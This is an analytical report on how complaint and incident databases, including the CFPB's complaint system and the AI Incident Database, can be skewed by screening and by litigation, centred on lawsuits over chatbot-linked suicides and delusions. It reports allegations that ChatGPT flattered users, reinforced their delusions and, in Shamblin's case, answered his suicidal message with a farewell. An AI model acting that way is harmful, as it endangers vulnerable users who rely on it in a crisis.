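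The outcomes are also hard to interpret. The CFPB reported that the three credit bureaus closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief, usually a change to the credit report, in 2024. They closed 2.1 million this way in 2025, although the share of complaints that received relief fell from roughly 52% to 41%. Some of the added complaints were probably right, but others may have succeeded because a bureau found it cheaper to delete an accurate entry than to verify it. The CFPB has also said that companies used different definitions of relief. No one has yet measured what share of the complaints comes from credit repair firms.

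### When the credit bureaus did the screening

The clearest evidence of the harm a screen can do comes from 2020 and 2021, when Equifax, Experian and TransUnion stopped giving a substantive response to complaints that they suspected a third party had helped with. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2022) found that the companies relied on "speculative criteria". The companies reported relief in nearly 25% of complaints in 2019 and in less than 2% in 2021.

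According to Financial Services Perspectives (2023), the automatic screening blocked complaints with generic language, even though some were probably not from third parties. A third party's involvement was also not a valid reason to ignore a complaint, because the law that created the CFPB defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative. A relative, a lawyer or an honest credit counselor may therefore file for someone else. The CFPB (2023) later concluded that the bureaus had failed to review most complaints because of "unsubstantiated conclusions" about who had sent them.

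The bureaus changed their approach in 2022. Foley & Lardner's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Issues 2022 Annual Report* shows that, around that time, the bureaus reported relief in 14% of complaints when screening was more common and in more than 56% when it was less common. Screening may not explain the entire difference, since the CFPB was also pressing the bureaus to respond, and a deletion does not prove that an entry was wrong. But if most of the screened complaints had been baseless, the bureaus probably would not have granted so many of them after looking into them.

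The company that screened each complaint was also its subject. A bureau that wrongly rejected a complaint saved the cost of an investigation, and the mistake harmed only the consumer. Manufacturers have a similar motive to object to reports on SaferProducts.gov, but the agency decides whether their objections are valid.

### The 2026 restrictions

In January 2026 the Consumer Data Industry Association (2026), which represents the credit bureaus, asked the CFPB for stricter intake. It wanted warnings at the start of the form, two-factor authentication, more identifying information and disclosure by third parties. It also wanted limits on the number of complaints from one internet address or phone number, with exceptions for legitimate organizations that registered. It asked that credit bureaus be allowed to remove a complaint from the totals if they had no record of a prior dispute with the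 consumer.

The CFPB adopted several of these ideas within months. On February 4 it added three pages of notices to the form, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB soliciting comments on how to improve consumer response intake form* (2026). It now tells consumers to dispute credit report information with the credit bureau before complaining about it, and to wait until the dispute is no longer active or more than 45 days have passed. Consumers must attest that they have done this and that the complaint is true. The notices appear even for complaints about mortgages or debt collectors, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026).

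In June the CFPB introduced two-factor authentication for new online accounts, which now require both an email address and a mobile phone number. It revised the form to emphasize that third parties must disclose their role, and announced plans to validate addresses. It was also considering new ways for companies to return complaints, such as when a consumer had not first disputed the entry or a user appeared to be abusing the process. The announcement included no limits on complaints per phone number or internet address.

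The CFPB argued that abuse slows the handling of legitimate complaints and makes the data an unreliable guide to what consumers experience. It also said that credit repair firms were using complaints to get around the dispute process Congress set up in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The National Consumer Law Center replied that the later law creating the CFPB requires it to accept complaints and does not make consumers contact the company first. The center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* objected that the CFPB had offered no evidence of widespread abuse and had not explained how it would distinguish abuse from legitimate complaints.

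Requiring a prior dispute is hard to enforce because consumers and bureaus often differ on whether one was filed. Since 2020, about 90% of consumers with a relevant complaint about any of the three bureaus have said they had already disputed the problem. From 2024 through mid-2025, Equifax confirmed a prior dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Experian's rate matched the consumers' own in 2024 and was higher in almost every month after that. If consumers were routinely lying, Experian's rate should have been low too, unless it confirms disputes without much checking. The gap more likely comes from differences in how the bureaus keep and match records.

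The CFPB had already tried a stricter version of this check, forwarding these complaints only if the consumer could give a tracking number for the earlier dispute. It dropped the requirement as "too stringent" because some people had lost the number or had been unable to file a dispute at all. In 2025, 15,868 complaints were specifically about difficulty submitting a dispute or getting information about one by phone. Other people have nothing to dispute because their complaint is about improper use of a report, such as a company looking at it without permission. These made up 30% of credit-reporting complaints in 2024.

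### What each check stopped and what it cost

The CFPB's oldest safeguard is to have the company confirm that the consumer is a customer. The agency normally publishes a complaint once the company has confirmed this, or after 15 days if the company has not responded. This check lets a bank spot a complaint meant for a different bank. But the three credit bureaus have files on most American adults, so almost any real name would pass. Credit repair firms also file complaints for people with real accounts, whom a lender would recognize as customers.

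Two-factor authentication makes it harder to open thousands of accounts automatically. A credit repair firm can still have each customer enter the code, so the check is likely to stop bots more often than it stops these firms. It also excludes people without a mobile phone from the online form, though the CFPB has long taken complaints by phone and mail.

Limits on complaints per internet address or phone number would stop more bulk filing but also affect more people who need help. The National Consumer Law Center points out that 22% of households, and 46% of those with very low incomes, have no home broadband. Many of these people would file from a library, legal aid office or domestic violence shelter, where users may share one internet address. A victim of identity theft might need to use one phone to complain about dozens of fraudulent accounts. A registration system could help libraries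 and legal aid offices, but some shelters might avoid it to protect their residents' confidentiality.

Requiring more identification also has drawbacks. The credit bureaus have good reason to want it, because they must not disclose a credit file to an impostor. But the National Consumer Law Center describes a case in which a woman sent TransUnion her Social Security card, a learner's permit and a utility bill, and the company still refused to block fraudulent information because of a small discrepancy in her address. The CFPB would also have to protect any birth dates and other personal data it collected.

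The table compares the main checks on what is known so far.

| Check | What it stopped | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields and reporter's name (SaferProducts.gov) | Anonymous and incomplete public reports | Warnings from people unwilling to give their names |
| Notice to the manufacturer and a waiting period | Some reports about the wrong product or company | About three weeks before the public sees a hazard, and years of litigation in Company Doe |
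| Company confirms the customer (CFPB) | Complaints about the wrong company, but few from credit repair firms | Up to 15 days' delay |
| Credit bureaus screen for generic wording | Third-party complaints, in unknown numbers, along with consumers' own | Relief fell from nearly 25% of complaints to under 2% |
| Notices and attestation | No published figure | An estimated 300,000 hours a year of consumers' time, and an unknown number who gave up |
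| Phone and email authentication | No published figure | Online access for people without a mobile phone |

The estimate of 300,000 hours comes from the National Consumer Law Center, which assumed that 6 million consumers would each spend one minute on each of the three notices. The true figure is probably lower, since many people file more than one complaint and some will click through without reading.

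In August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing consumers' own accounts of what happened. It said these narratives were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and that publishing them needlessly harmed companies' reputations. Those published earlier remain in its online reading room. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, deputy director Diane Thompson called the decision a way of concealing corporate wrongdoing. In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, ProPublica reporter Jacobs (2026) described repeatedly using the narratives to find larger problems.

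Removing the narratives doesn't correct the number of complaints and makes it harder to interpret, although the CFPB is right that the narratives are one-sided. Goodman and Nordin could estimate how many VAERS reports were related to litigation because the public files included what people had written. An outside researcher could have searched the CFPB's narratives in the same way, for identical paragraphs or demands for "wet ink" contracts, and estimated how many complaints came from a shared template. For new complaints, only the CFPB, the companies and the agencies it shares the text with can now do that.

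## The AI Incident Database and lawsuits as sources

SaferProducts.gov and the CFPB both contact a company before publishing a complaint about it. The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of harms and near harms involving AI, instead check a public document, which anyone can submit. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the archive when it held more than 750 incidents. The archive's incident numbers had passed 1,600 by August 2026.

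The AI Incident Database (AIID) was inspired by cybersecurity's Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each software flaw a single number that everyone can cite. The AIID likewise aims to give each harmful event one number, however many people write about it. This makes it harder to inflate than VAERS. But its editors treat court filings as good evidence, and they can record several lawsuits as separate incidents.

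### From submission to record

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current procedure, dated October 1. Daniel Atherton edits many of the records, and Sean McGregor founded the database. In the guide, a "report" is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, and an "incident" is the editors' own entry about the event. In VAERS, by contrast, a report is someone's account of an illness.

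The submitter fills in a form with the document's web address, title, author, date and full text. An editor compares the text with the original and asks five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help cause the harm? The usual test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.
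4. Did someone suffer harm, or come close to it, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

If a document describes a danger but no event, the editor files it as an "issue". A large number of complaints does not make something an incident if no harm occurred. Thousands of reports that a chatbot was offline would not count as an incident unless the outage had serious consequences, such as interrupting emergency care.

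The editor then searches for an existing incident about the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the new document to it as another report, even if the document concerns a later lawsuit, recall or official finding. The AI Incident Database's page on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, includes two shootings whose suspects had reportedly used the chatbot. One has 46 reports and the other 44, but each counts as one incident.

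For a new event, the editor writes a title and a summary of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and tags the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (whoever put the system to use), the people harmed and the systems involved. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to use words such as "allegedly" while a lawsuit is pending and after a settlement in which the company admits nothing. Once a court or regulator formally finds a violation, the editor can state the finding directly. They write that the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim".

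### How the AIID differs from VAERS

AIID editors read every document, so they can catch problems that VAERS leaves to its users. They would group three or four articles about a woman injured by Essure under one incident, while the FDA's files could hold three or four separate records about her. An AIID editor would also have asked for a source before publishing James Laidler's Incredible Hulk report.

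A burst of lawsuits also affects the two databases differently. In VAERS, the extra reports appear in the months when claimants file them. AIID editors date an incident by when the harm happened, and use a lawsuit's filing date only if they cannot establish an earlier date. Ten lawsuits filed in November over harms in the spring could therefore add ten incidents to the spring. A graph by incident date would show harms rising months before the lawsuits, even if editors recorded those harms only because of the lawsuits.

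Unlike CDC and the FDA, the AIID's editors do not look for statistical signals. They do not calculate a PRR, so a large number of lawsuits cannot push a product over an official threshold. But they also have nothing like the Vaccine Safety Datalink for testing a pattern once someone notices it. Outside researchers can download the data and run their own comparisons.

A user's own account can meet the requirement for a public document. Atherton and McGregor accept a firsthand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it. The only report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1031* is a user's account, stored on Google Drive, of a conversation with ChatGPT during a suicidal crisis. Anyone can put a document on Google Drive, so this source offers little more assurance than a VAERS report, though the account may be accurate and the incident's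 title presents it as an allegation.

Repeats of a known case can have even less supporting evidence, because they do not need to have been reported anywhere else. The AIID calls these repeats "variants", meaning separate events that involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms. It groups them under the first incident and invites readers to submit their own.

### Why a lawsuit passes the test

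Atherton and McGregor want editors to prefer primary public documents as the first source for a new incident. They count court filings among these, along with regulators' notices, recall reports and official investigations. Court filings include both judges' rulings and the complaints that open lawsuits. A judge rules after hearing from both sides, but a complaint gives only the plaintiff's account, written by a lawyer to win the case.

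A complaint also contains the information needed to answer the AIID's questions. To sue over a product, a lawyer generally has to identify it, describe what happened to the client, allege that the product contributed and claim an injury. Those details cover the first four questions, and the complaint itself can serve as the source for the fifth. Most competently written complaints against a chatbot company would probably meet the database's criteria. A family with the same experience but no lawyer or press coverage may have no document to submit. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that access to the legal system affects which harms the database records.

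They do offer some protection against one-sided sources. Editors should consider whether a document comes from the harmed party, the company, a regulator or a journalist, and the best records often combine primary documents with independent reporting. For a new lawsuit, though, a news article may add little to the complaint. The AI Incident Database's record of a Colorado man's suicide uses a Futurism story about the lawsuit over his death. If an article mainly summarizes a complaint, citing both still gives readers little more than the plaintiff's account.

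The third question, about cause, is hard to answer from any source. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable to an editor from information that nobody can obtain. A chat log is often unavailable because the company or the family has it. But even with a complete log, nobody can establish whether someone would have died without the chatbot, because that depends on events that never happened. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps, and that editors of incident databases should record uncertainty instead of waiting to resolve it.

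One classification scheme built on the AIID marks each technical cause of a failure as "known" or "potential" and saves the passage that supports it. In 2024 it covered 188 incidents, about a quarter of the archive. It would be of limited use for a suicide, because it classifies why a system failed and does not cover whether the person had other reasons to die.

In most records, then, only the word "allegedly" indicates the uncertainty. People who read the title will see it, but it doesn't affect totals. An incident based on an untested complaint adds as much to a company's count as one based on a court's verdict.

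Lawsuits are already common in one small category. At least eight incidents carry the tag *ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation*, and four of those eight mention a lawsuit in their title or summary. These numbers are far too small to estimate the share precisely. Lawyers may not have submitted any of these reports, since lawsuits attract news coverage that editors or other readers can submit.

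The lawsuits may also have revealed harms that would otherwise have stayed private, as lawyers' reports on docetaxel may have done. Few people outside a family see its members' conversations with a chatbot. Deleting the four incidents would remove some of the most detailed accounts in the category, and would be a mistake if the allegations are true.

### Seven lawsuits against OpenAI

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California state courts. Fortune (2025) reported that the groups filed the suits on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The other three cases concerned delusions and other mental health crises.

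According to The Star's *'Artificial evil'* (2025), all seven complaints ended their first paragraph with the same allegation, that the tragedy was "the predictable result of Defendants' deliberate design choices". Shared wording is expected when the same lawyers write seven complaints, and, as with the CFPB's template letters, it does not make any one account false.

The AIID's rules allow editors to record these cases in several ways. The current guide appeared almost a year after the lawsuits, but it kept the earlier distinctions between incidents, variants and reports.

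Although the lawyers filed the seven lawsuits together, the cases are not one event, because the people had separate conversations and suffered harm at different times. The rule for campaigns lets an editor treat many acts as one incident when the same people carried them out for a common purpose, as in a disinformation operation. That rule does not fit well either, because nobody coordinated the alleged harms.

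An editor could treat all seven cases as variants of existing incidents, which would add nothing to OpenAI's total. The Tech Justice Law Project attributes all seven to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered through ChatGPT. The four deaths resemble the earlier death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. His death is the subject of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192*. The three other cases resemble earlier reports of delusions.

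But editors may also create separate incidents when grouping would hide important differences between people, places or responses. One of the seven plaintiffs, Jacob Irwin, already had his own incident, so this approach could add at most six more. Editors following the rules could therefore add anywhere from zero to six incidents to OpenAI's total for the same lawsuits.

At least two of the seven people have their own incidents in the AI Incident Database. *Incident 1259* (2025) concerns Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan who died in July 2025. Atherton created it on November 8, two days after the lawsuits were filed, and its only report is a CNN story. He listed Raine's death as a similar incident but did not make Shamblin's a variant of it.

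The choice is defensible because the record lists a different model, GPT-4 Turbo, and Atherton and McGregor advise against calling something a variant when the system is uncertain. However, the lawyers blame GPT-4o in Shamblin's case as well as the others. If they are right, the two deaths involve the same model, and the argument for grouping them is stronger.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1151* describes how ChatGPT reportedly encouraged Irwin's theory of faster-than-light travel before he was hospitalized. The record came from a Wall Street Journal article, which was still its only report in August 2026. The lawsuit therefore didn't increase the count, as the rules intend, but nobody had added it to the record either.

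Irwin's record doesn't mention that he sued, and editors could miss the end of a case in the same way. The VAERS reports stayed unchanged after the vaccine court ruled against the autism claims. AIID editors could do better by attaching a ruling, rewording a summary or removing an incident if the evidence of AI involvement is discredited, but someone has to notice the ruling first.

Other records in the AI Incident Database cover several people at once. *Incident 1106*, for example, covers several chatbot users with delusions. When Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in 2026 over alleged harms from AI, an article about the lawsuit went into *Incident 1253*, an existing entry on mental health crises among ChatGPT users. The state's lawsuit therefore didn't increase the total number of incidents, although one family's lawsuit did.

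This inconsistency extends beyond lawsuits. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. The AIID treats the scandal as one incident, though each family's case could have been a separate one. It has separate entries for some Tesla crashes, but one entry for a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. The problem will grow with the use of chatbots, because even a rare failure can affect thousands of people when millions use the same system.

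An editor can consider seven lawsuits one at a time, but mass litigation like that over tenofovir would be harder to handle. If lawyers filed 500 separate lawsuits against a chatbot company and editors treated each like Shamblin's, the archive would grow by almost a third. Editors could prevent this by grouping the cases as variants, but they would then need to check hundreds of complaints to see whether the systems, causes and harms matched.

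### AIAAIC and the OECD monitor

Like the AIID, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository reviews submissions from the public. Paeth and colleagues note that it indexes similar public reports but uses different methods, so its totals are not directly comparable with the AIID's.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software collects and classifies news stories for the monitor, and AI writes the summaries. A law firm that gets its case into the news can therefore get it into the monitor without submitting anything.

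The monitor has at least two records that each cover all seven lawsuits filed on November 6. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) is dated the day of the filing, and *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) is dated five days later. An earlier record, *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), covers only Allan Brooks, one of the plaintiffs.

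Raine's death appears in one AIID incident with nine reports, but the monitor has at least two records of it, and apparently three:

- *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), from August 2025
- *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), from November, which does not name the boy but matches his age, state and lawsuit
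- *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026), from April 2026

A count of OECD records would therefore overstate the number of deaths in Raine's case and understate the number of people in the joint filing. New coverage of an old case can produce another record, so a lawsuit that stays in the news for years could add several records to the total.

The automated text is also less careful with allegations than the text the AIID's editors write. According to the monitor's first record of the seven lawsuits, ChatGPT's use "allegedly led to" harm. According to the second, its use "is directly linked to multiple suicides". The April 2026 record states as fact that ChatGPT gave Raine encouragement related to self-harm and that its use "directly led to severe harm". The November record mentions that OpenAI had denied responsibility, but the April record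 does not.

### Incident counts as safety rates

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to use incident counts to compare safety rates without a defensible denominator and an account of what the database misses. They expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news. A company's total may also be high because it sells many products or because editors once used a tag too freely. Merging two versions of a company's name can change its total without any new incidents.

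Such decisions can change incident counts, as the tags for OpenAI show. In Raine's incident, OpenAI is tagged as both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. In Shamblin's, OpenAI is tagged only as the developer, and Shamblin himself as the deployer. A researcher counting the incidents in which OpenAI deployed a system would include Raine's death but not Shamblin's, though both were using ChatGPT.

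The *AI Incident Tracker*, from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses the AIID's data to rank developers by number of incidents. In one version, OpenAI came first with 14% of incidents since 2015 involving the ten most frequently reported developers, and Meta came second with 10%. The ranking is easy to misread because these shares are not adjusted for how many people used each company's products. MIT does not call them safety rates, and it cautions that a language model classified the underlying reports. It also notes that the developer is unknown in almost half of all incidents, which could change the ranking.

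MIT found that incidents involving OpenAI rose sharply in 2023, after the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. The number of people using ChatGPT and the number of journalists writing about it also soared, so the rise might not mean that the product was unusually harmful. If one chatbot has 500 million users and 50 incidents, and another has 5 million users and 5 incidents, the second has a tenth as many incidents but ten times as many per user.

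Even with an accurate number of users, these counts would not give a rate of harm, because one incident can cover a single person or many. Shamblin's death and Incident 1253 each add one to OpenAI's total, but Incident 1253 includes OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence each week. Those signs do not mean that ChatGPT caused the problem, and under the current guide, an estimate without identifiable events would normally be an issue rather than an incident. Incident 1253 also draws on press accounts of people who were hospitalized or died.

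## Complaints and lawsuits about chatbots and mental health

The seven lawsuits from November 2025 are now part of a much larger group of claims that chatbots drove people to suicide or into delusions. These claims are the closest AI parallel to the thimerosal claims because a few law firms represent many people with similar complaints, the cause of the harm is disputed, and advocacy groups collect accounts from some of the same people. But there appears to be no published evidence that litigation-related reports have distorted an AI database.

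### The lawsuits so far

Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, was the first company to face such a suit. In October 2024 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project sued it over the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had talked with its chatbots for months. By November 2025 the two groups had six cases pending against the company in federal courts. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since settled a suit over a teenager's suicide. A settlement ends a case without a ruling on whether the chatbot caused the death.

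In August 2025, the law firm Edelson, representing Adam Raine's parents, brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. That December, the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified the delusions of the son who killed her (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). Edelson has also sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot drew a man into a delusional spiral and sent him on armed "missions".

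In February 2026, a California judge combined 12 of the ChatGPT cases into one coordinated proceeding (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). One judge will manage the evidence and motions for all of them, though the cases may still go to separate trials. OpenAI supported the petition, but Adam Raine's father and one other plaintiff opposed it, so the plaintiffs do not all act together.

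There is no reliable total of pending cases. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) puts the number of private suits against OpenAI in the "dozens". The main groups are these:

| Cases against OpenAI | Number | Court |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cases coordinated in February 2026 | 12 | California state court |
| Later mental health suits related to them or expected to join | At least 5 | California state court |
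| Suits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, September 2026 | 30 | Federal court in San Francisco |
| Suits by US states, June and October 2026 | 9 | Each state's own courts |

These numbers are a poor guide to how many people chatbots have harmed. The 30 suits in the third row all concern one shooting, in British Columbia in February 2026. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that students, teachers and a principal filed them, and that the families of seven other victims had sued in April because OpenAI did not alert the police to the alleged shooter. The eight states that sued on October 14 filed separately but have the same lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their complaints contain large identical passages. A database that treated each state's complaint as an independent source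 would count the same examples several times.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe when it was not. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users and that no system can be perfect. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

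### How claimants find lawyers

In their November 2025 petition to coordinate the cases, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project called chatbot harm "a newly emerging mass tort", meaning a large group of similar injury claims. They cited as precedent a proceeding that involved 600 breast implant cases. They also told the court they were investigating "dozens of other potential claimants", but did not say in that passage how those people had found them.

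Some people who complain about chatbots may have seen a law firm's publicity. Edelson (2026) lists its wrongful death, mass-casualty and stalking cases against AI companies on its website and describes several as the first of their kind. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), as the project now calls itself, announced three new suits in a press release with links to the full complaints. Pages like these inform the public, but they can also attract clients with similar stories.

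It is unclear how much law firms advertise for clients with complaints about chatbots, or whether the advertising leads anyone to file a report. The effect on reporting is uncertain even for drugs, where lawyers have long advertised. There is better evidence that some people reach a lawyer through a support group.

### The Human Line Project

Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, started the Human Line Project in March 2025, after a relative who had come to believe that his ChatGPT persona was sentient went into a psychiatric hospital for three weeks. Patriquin (2025) reports in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* that Brisson sent questionnaires to more than 100 people, most of whom had posted about AI delusions on Reddit. Ten answered in the first week, and six of them described a hospitalization or a death. People with the worst experiences may have been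 the most likely to post and to reply, so these answers do not show how often AI delusions end in hospitalization or death.

By November 2025 the group had documented more than 240 cases. Its roughly 15 staff and volunteers search online forums for stories of harm and send questionnaires to the users or their relatives. The questions cover topics such as hospital stays, lost jobs and whether the person believes the AI is conscious. Patriquin mentions no procedure for confirming the answers, for example with medical records. Researchers and journalists access the accounts through the group, which puts them in touch with people willing to share.

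The group also runs an online support forum with about 200 members, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Friends and relatives can join, so the number of members is not a second count of cases.

Human Line has a documented link to the lawsuits because it refers people to lawyers. The people it referred to the Tech Justice Law Project include Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto. Over three weeks, ChatGPT had convinced him that he had made a mathematical discovery with dangerous consequences. Brooks had received one of Brisson's questionnaires. He became Human Line's first employee in September 2025 and sued OpenAI two months later. The AI Recovery Collective has a similar link to the lawsuits. Tech Observer reported that its founder, Paul Hebert, sued OpenAI in May 2026.

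A support group has good reason to refer an injured member to a lawyer, and the referral does not make the member's account less likely to be true. Human Line was collecting accounts five months before anyone sued OpenAI over a death, so those lawsuits cannot have prompted the earliest accounts. But Human Line aims to make AI companies change by showing the harm they do, and Brisson expects that change to start in the courts. The group looks for people whom chatbots have hurt and has no reason to look for people who used them without trouble.

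The larger risk for a database is double counting. Brooks has told his story to Human Line, The New York Times and NPR, and again in his lawsuit. The OECD's monitor also has a record of him. A researcher who combined these sources without checking names could count him five times.

Publicity has also led people to come forward with their own stories. A man in upstate New York, whom NPR calls James, had spent $900 on computer equipment to free what he believed was a sentient chatbot. He was still planning to free it when he read the Times article about Brooks, recognized his own experience, and joined the group. The article added a case to the known total, but it had not caused his delusion and may have helped end it. Similarly, most of the late reports that followed the rotavirus announcement of July 1999 turned out to be true.

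### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, keeps complaints about companies in a database called Consumer Sentinel. According to FedScoop, the database is mainly for sharing information among law enforcement agencies, and the FTC does not respond to each complaint. Reporters have obtained complaints about AI through public records requests. Those FedScoop received ranged from poor customer service to claims that AI systems had joked about sexually assaulting children. Officials had removed the names, and FedScoop had not verified the claims.

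Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* used the same kind of request to obtain complaints about ChatGPT, some of which described worsening mental illness. Wired requested every complaint that mentioned ChatGPT and received 200, dated from January 2023 through mid-August 2025. Seven alleged that ChatGPT had caused delusions, paranoia or a similar crisis.

Seven complaints cannot show how common such crises are, but their timing is useful. The complaints Wired obtained end about two weeks before the Raine family sued, so no lawsuit against OpenAI over a suicide could have prompted any of them. Anyone could now request the complaints filed since then. If many more of those alleged delusions, and if they mentioned attorneys or repeated phrases from the lawsuits, litigation would probably explain part of the increase.

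There is no documented case of a lawyer filing these complaints for clients. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* does, however, describe a request for the FTC's investigative records on companion chatbots, and it links that request to plaintiffs. The released complaints have no names, so an outsider cannot tell whether the person who wrote one later sued.

### What would reveal a distortion

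Nobody seems to have measured the share of litigation-related reports in an AI incident database, as Goodman and Nordin did for VAERS, so the lack of evidence that litigation distorts these databases is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

The effect of litigation would be easiest to check in the AIID because its sources are public. A researcher could take every incident about chatbots and self-harm or delusions, mark those whose earliest source is a lawsuit or an article about one, and recalculate each company's total without them. Muñoz and Dal Pan similarly compared FAERS signals with and without litigation reports. A large difference would show that the totals depend on litigation, although the incidents could all be real.

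The wording of reports could also help show whether lawsuits influenced them, just as the word "thimerosal" in a VAERS report suggested that the writer knew the theory that it caused autism. Someone describing a brother's delusions has little reason to mention GPT-4o, the model that the lawsuits blame, or to call the chatbot "sycophantic". A sudden rise in such terms after a wave of lawsuits would suggest that people filing reports had picked them up from the lawsuits, though news coverage could have the same effect.

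If reports arrived in the weeks after a lawsuit but described harms from many months earlier, the lawsuit probably prompted people to report. If reports tripled while the share of users showing signs of crisis stayed the same, the increase would be due to more reporting rather than more harm.

Lawsuits can also keep incidents out of databases. McGregor argues that companies are reluctant to document harms because plaintiffs' lawyers could obtain the records. He suggests that companies' own lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. So litigation could lead to more reports from claimants and fewer from developers, who often know most about what went wrong.

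### Evidence from outside the lawsuits

OpenAI's own estimates do not depend on anyone choosing to report. The company estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people, more than 2,000 times the number of cases Human Line had documented. In October 2025 OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of active users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (cited in Ajmani et al., 2025), which would be about 1.2 million people.

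These figures have the denominator that VAERS usually lacks. But they count signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and NPR could not verify the 0.07%. OpenAI, which has an interest in a low figure, decides what counts as a sign. More importantly, the estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused any of these signs. If 0.07% of similar people who never used a chatbot would show the same signs in an average week, ChatGPT might be adding nothing to the total. If the normal figure were 0.05%, ChatGPT might account for 160,000 of the 560,000. The estimates do show that even a small effect would involve many people.

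Doctors have also begun to publish cases. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who started using ChatGPT heavily while writing his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness, and doctors found no sign of drug use or physical disease. Seven months after leaving the hospital he had no symptoms and was working full time.

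This is stronger evidence than an unverified complaint because psychiatrists examined the patient and ruled out some other explanations. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But a first episode of mania often comes at about this age, and staying up to pursue a grand project can be an early symptom. A single case cannot show whether heavy use of ChatGPT brought on the illness, or the illness led to the heavy use and ChatGPT then made it worse.

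Some bereaved families have spoken publicly without suing. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a young woman whose parents, the journalist Laura Reiley and Jonathan Rottenberg, decided not to sue after her suicide. Reiley has campaigned for changes in the AI industry, so she is not a neutral witness, but she is not seeking damages. If such accounts resemble those in the lawsuits, lawyers are less likely to have shaped the features they share.

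### What a transcript can prove

Medical records could confirm that a child described in a VAERS report had autism, but not that mercury had caused it. A claim about a chatbot is usually about what was said in a conversation, and a record of that conversation often survives.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes ChatGPT's reply when Zane Shamblin indicated, at about four in the morning, that it was time to end his life. The reply was a farewell that included "you did good". Because the family has a copy of the conversation, nobody has to rely on a relative's memory of it. If OpenAI still has the conversation, it can compare its copy with the family's, which would expose an altered message or a misleading excerpt.

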